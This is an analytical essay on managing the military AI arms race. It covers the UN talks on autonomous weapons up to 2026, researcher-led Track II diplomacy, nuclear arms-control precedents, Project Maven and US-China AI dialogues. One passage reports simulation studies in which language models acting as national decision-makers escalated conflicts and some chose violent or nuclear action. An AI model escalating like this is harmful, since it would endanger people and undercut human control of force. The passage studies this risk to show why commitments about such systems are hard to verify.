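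### The UN talks from 2013 to 2026

The negotiations over a ban began quickly. By October 2016, 14 countries had called for a preventive ban, and Sauer could find no government that openly argued for building autonomous weapons, although Israel and the United States said the weapons might have benefits. But Sauer also said the CCW, where the talks took place, was known as "a place where good ideas go to die a slow death". Its members decide by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a treaty. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually signed treaties outside it.

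In December 2016 the members set up a formal group of government experts, which first met the following year. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the members asked the group to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group finished that work in September 2026 (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, called the agreement among 130 states a first success. The agreement went to a review conference in Geneva that November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

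The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. In a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" on the weapons. Governments now have two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator.

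Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while the summary that Ziegler quotes lists the United States among the opponents. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to both countries.

The record favours Geist on timing. Thirteen years after the talks began, there was no ban, and armed forces had not waited for one. Russia has made wide use in Ukraine of the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say it reportedly uses AI to select them. If those reports are right, it is too late for a preventive ban on at least one kind of autonomous weapon. US and Russian opposition to a ban is also what one would expect if both countries already saw themselves as competitors in military AI.

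No one adopted a ban, so the record can't show that one would have been useless. The campaign for a ban did persuade governments. Support grew from 14 countries to nearly 100, although the 14 had called for a preventive ban and the later group supported a binding agreement of any kind. In 2016 Sauer proposed that like-minded countries make their own treaty if the Geneva talks failed, as others had done with landmines. Such a treaty could bind its members and make autonomous weapons less respectable elsewhere, but the United States and Russia could stay out.

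## What managing the race means and whether researchers can do it

Geist's alternative to a ban could begin without the consent of the United States, Russia or any other government. Geist asked AI and robotics researchers to cultivate a security culture, monitor AI weapons technology and build the basis for Track II talks.

### The three proposals in practice

A university group might write software to pick out whale calls in noisy underwater recordings, and a navy could adapt it to listen for submarines. In a group with a security culture, somebody raises this before publication, and the group already has a way of dealing with it. It might publish everything, withhold the trained model, turn down a naval sponsor, or tell arms-control specialists what has become possible. The worry is much older than Geist's essay. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*,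 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum expected armed forces to take over civilian advances in AI. A security culture would make that concern part of ordinary work instead of leaving it to a few dissenters.

It could also go wrong by becoming a culture of secrecy. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history cites a case study that found his success limited or ambiguous, although the effort probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. According to another study in the review, secrecy can destroy the trust that cooperation needs. It would also limit what researchers could contribute to Track II diplomacy.

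Monitoring means finding out what armed forces are building and whether it works. For example, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public information to list 26 military systems. Researchers can judge technical papers, tenders and manufacturers' claims better than most diplomats can. If a navy claimed that it could follow every submarine in an ocean, researchers could say whether that was plausible. Their assessment might calm a government that would otherwise react to the claim, and it would help negotiators choose limits that inspectors could check. But outsiders will miss secret programmes, which may matter most.

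In Track II talks, researchers would compare their findings with colleagues from rival countries, try out definitions and report back to officials. Governments could reject any idea from the talks, since they would not have proposed it themselves. If they later decided to negotiate, they would have some tested wording and people on the other side who understood it.

The first result might be a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting weapons. The think tank CNAS (2021) gives the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a Cold War example. The American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other, but neither had to give up any ships. Rules for uncrewed vessels could work the same way, for instance by requiring them to signal that no one is on board.

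### How experts prepared the missile-defence treaty

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the nuclear danger. Their meetings became the Pugwash Conferences. Over the next few years, experts at Harvard, MIT and RAND developed a theory of arms control that did not depend on friendship between rivals. Peczeli (2024) points out that in 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin presented arms control as a tool for managing competition, much as its advocates do now.

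The theory led to the strange conclusion that a country could make war more likely by defending its cities against missiles. Its rival would fear that the country could strike first, then use its defences to stop the weakened retaliation. The rival would add missiles, and in a crisis it might feel pressed to fire early. According to the theory, both countries would be safer if they left their cities exposed.

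The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the spread of these ideas in a 1992 article. He called the American experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share knowledge, standards for judging claims and a policy goal. They worked out the ideas among themselves, then brought them into government. For example, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

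Persuading the Soviet side took longer. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency, argued against missile defences to sceptical Soviet colleagues. Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the idea when President Johnson raised it. But Soviet scientists kept hearing the argument at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group, and some advised their government, which signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

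Experts were only one cause. By then each country could photograph the other's launch sites from space, missile defences had proved expensive and easy to overwhelm, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the American system would be better than theirs. Adler's account is most convincing when it explains why both governments saw a limit on defences as a gain for themselves. It also shows that the experts had access to leaders in both capitals, which many AI researchers lack. Even with that access, the treaty came 15 years after the first meeting.

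### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, took three lessons from nuclear history. Norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of weapons. Organised communities of experts can help start arms control. Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures caused by a system's complexity rather than one person's mistake. Maas therefore thought assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate.

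Maas cites Geist's essay, and the lesson about experts gives Geist's programme a fuller historical basis. Hatz cites both works on why limits on software are hard to verify, and on how norms, transparency and expert communities can help where verification fails. But Maas was less fatalistic than Geist's title, and thought nuclear history showed that states can slow or even avert arms races. The lesson about accidents is a problem for both Geist and the campaigners, because governments could agree, with experts' help, to keep people in control and still end up with systems that nobody can control in practice.

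The closest recent counterpart to Geist's proposal is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, ten years after Geist's essay. They argue that arms control has reduced past dangers, that diplomats and inspectors are unprepared for AI, and that AI researchers must therefore take a leading role. They cite Adler and Pugwash, but not Geist.

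Fujimoto and Benz put more weight than Geist did on inventing ways to verify an agreement. Their model is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built equipment to distinguish the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nothing comparable can show how an AI system will behave in a crisis. In one experiment they describe, five language models acted as decision-makers for simulated nations. All five escalated to some degree, and most sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. Simulations can't establish how often a real command system would behave this way, but they show why a promise about such a system would be hard to check.

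Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military system inspectors could see, such as its code, training data, logs or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They also propose testing whether the computing power behind a military AI system is a good measure of how dangerous it is. If it is, governments could agree to limit computing power and monitor the hardware. That might work for large models trained in data centres, but it looks much less promising for the targeting software in a small drone.

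Vermeer (2024) draws a similar boundary in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggesting that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI increases by degrees, so negotiators would find it harder to decide where to set a limit for AI.

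Hatz lists further differences: private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and no event like Hiroshima has given governments a common view of the danger. Hatz still finds the analogy useful as a source of concepts and warnings. Geist's programme relies on it more heavily, because it depends on experts again being able to influence rival governments. A study of nuclear safety cooperation in Hatz's review suggests this could be difficult, because transferring more complex safety technology required more trust, as each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI researchers could probably explain to a rival why command software should shut down safely when its data are corrupt, but helping the rival test that software would be much harder.

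### Project Maven and the US–China talks

The best-known action by AI workers against a military project came in 2018, two years after Geist's essay. Google employees learned that their company was supplying Project Maven with software to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

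The employees noticed a military use of their work and changed their employer's policy, as one would hope in a security culture, but other contractors continued the programme. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and by 2026 the Pentagon was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), citing a Military Times investigation, reports that the system probably contributed to a mistaken attack on a school because its old data still classified the site as a military compound.

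Maven shows the limits of refusal more than those of Geist's programme. Staff at one company can refuse to do the work, but the customer can hire another company. Geist wanted researchers to prepare restrictions that would bind governments, but the Google protest had no counterpart in China and offered no proposal for the two countries to discuss.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, and its participants discussed placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* describes support for this kind of back-channel diplomacy but acknowledges many uncertainties about how to influence international policy.

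Official contacts followed in 2024, when American and Chinese representatives met in Geneva for their first extended session on AI risks. According to a column in Blitz, the meeting produced no concrete breakthrough. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The order of events resembles Adler's account, in which experts talk first and leaders agree later, but it doesn't prove that the experts persuaded anyone. The United States had already adopted the same rule for its own forces in 2022.

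In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Researchers could help make this kind of confidence-building measure useful. If an uncrewed American vessel turned towards a Chinese warship because of a software fault, a quick explanation might prevent a fight, but the Chinese officers would need some reason to believe it. Experts from both countries could agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and which records would support the explanation.

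The presidents' talks in Shenzhen two months later produced a broader but weaker understanding. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November 2026 report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, said that no written statement included this agreement. China's account contained the more general phrase "always under human control". Being involved could mean anything from approving a computer's target in five seconds to spending an hour checking it. Without a text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the understanding, because what each has promised is unclear. Working out that text would be a suitable task for Track II talks.

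### Objections from campaigners and sceptics

Campaigners for a ban can object that managing the race makes it seem normal, and that researchers who spend years on hotlines and definitions may give governments a respectable reason to keep building weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) urges restraint before a technology takes military forms that are hard to restrict. The race already seems normal to some people. Quaranto, a peace scholar, describes national security elites who say it is under way and must be won, and cites the Pentagon's plan to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

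The Cold War gives campaigners some support, since both countries kept adding warheads after the missile-defence treaty. Geist could answer that the treaty still removed one reason to add them, and that arms control was always meant to manage competition. Campaigning and management can also help each other. CNAS (2022) notes that civil society campaigns can stigmatise a weapon, making it easier to control. A researcher could work for a ban in Geneva and also attend Track II talks on uses the ban would not cover.

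Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat. American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They think inspectors could not help because the same model can draft a legal document and then an online fraud without any visible change. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and to move as quickly as possible itself.

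The history of biological weapons supports this objection. The 1972 convention banning them had no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. A ban on a kind of military software could fail in the same way.

The objection is weaker against the modest steps Geist would take first. An incident channel doesn't require either side to disarm, and a government can disregard a false explanation. Dodge and Hochberg also deny that inspectors could monitor computing power, yet their own policy depends on tracking chips well enough to keep them from China, and they admit that present controls let some through. Better tracking could support an agreement as well as an embargo, though it would reveal more about the size of a programme than about its purpose.

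Some ways of managing the race need no cooperation between rivals, so a government could pursue them even if it expected every treaty to fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the United States has less to fear from a rival's breakthrough and less reason to rush.

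In practice, researchers may not be well placed to manage the race. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Employees who object may lose influence or their jobs, and those who work on secret projects cannot discuss them with Chinese colleagues. University researchers are freer to talk but often know less about the most advanced systems.

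The nuclear experts had influence despite their military ties. Ruina had run the Pentagon's research agency, and Wiesner rose to power through military research. They could explain to officials why a weapon they knew well would make the country less safe. AI researchers at companies with defence contracts might do the same if their employers and governments allowed them to meet foreign colleagues. Geist's programme therefore needs official tolerance, even though it can start without official agreement.

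### Geist's later work on governance

Geist's later work gives more weight to governments and their interests. In 2025 Geist and three others wrote RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, which Hatz summarises. The report examines the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

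The four-author paper concludes that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint. This is compatible with the 2016 essay, since Track II talks are one way to develop such an understanding. But it makes the conditions for success more demanding, because researchers can lay a foundation for years without result if governments do not think restraint serves them.

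Geist's work still centers on managing competition, but the danger it addresses now extends well beyond weapons. In 2015 he called fears of superintelligent machines a distraction from military AI. RAND's list of his publications includes a 2025 work that treats such machines as worth studying but looks for what even they could not do. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which Geist co-wrote, goes further, arguing that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their own affairs, and that this requires a global security architecture to keep competing powers stable enough.

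Geist has also returned to monitoring in a new form. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adapts models of populations and ecosystems to produce three indicators of AI risk. The indicators are meant to inform governance in general, and monitoring is no longer a task only for researchers watching for new weapons.

Yuan (2026) introduced a Chinese translation of the paper by Predd and colleagues within a month of the paper's publication, in a notice from a Fudan University centre that was also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Yuan highlighted the claim that, despite their rivalry, neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.
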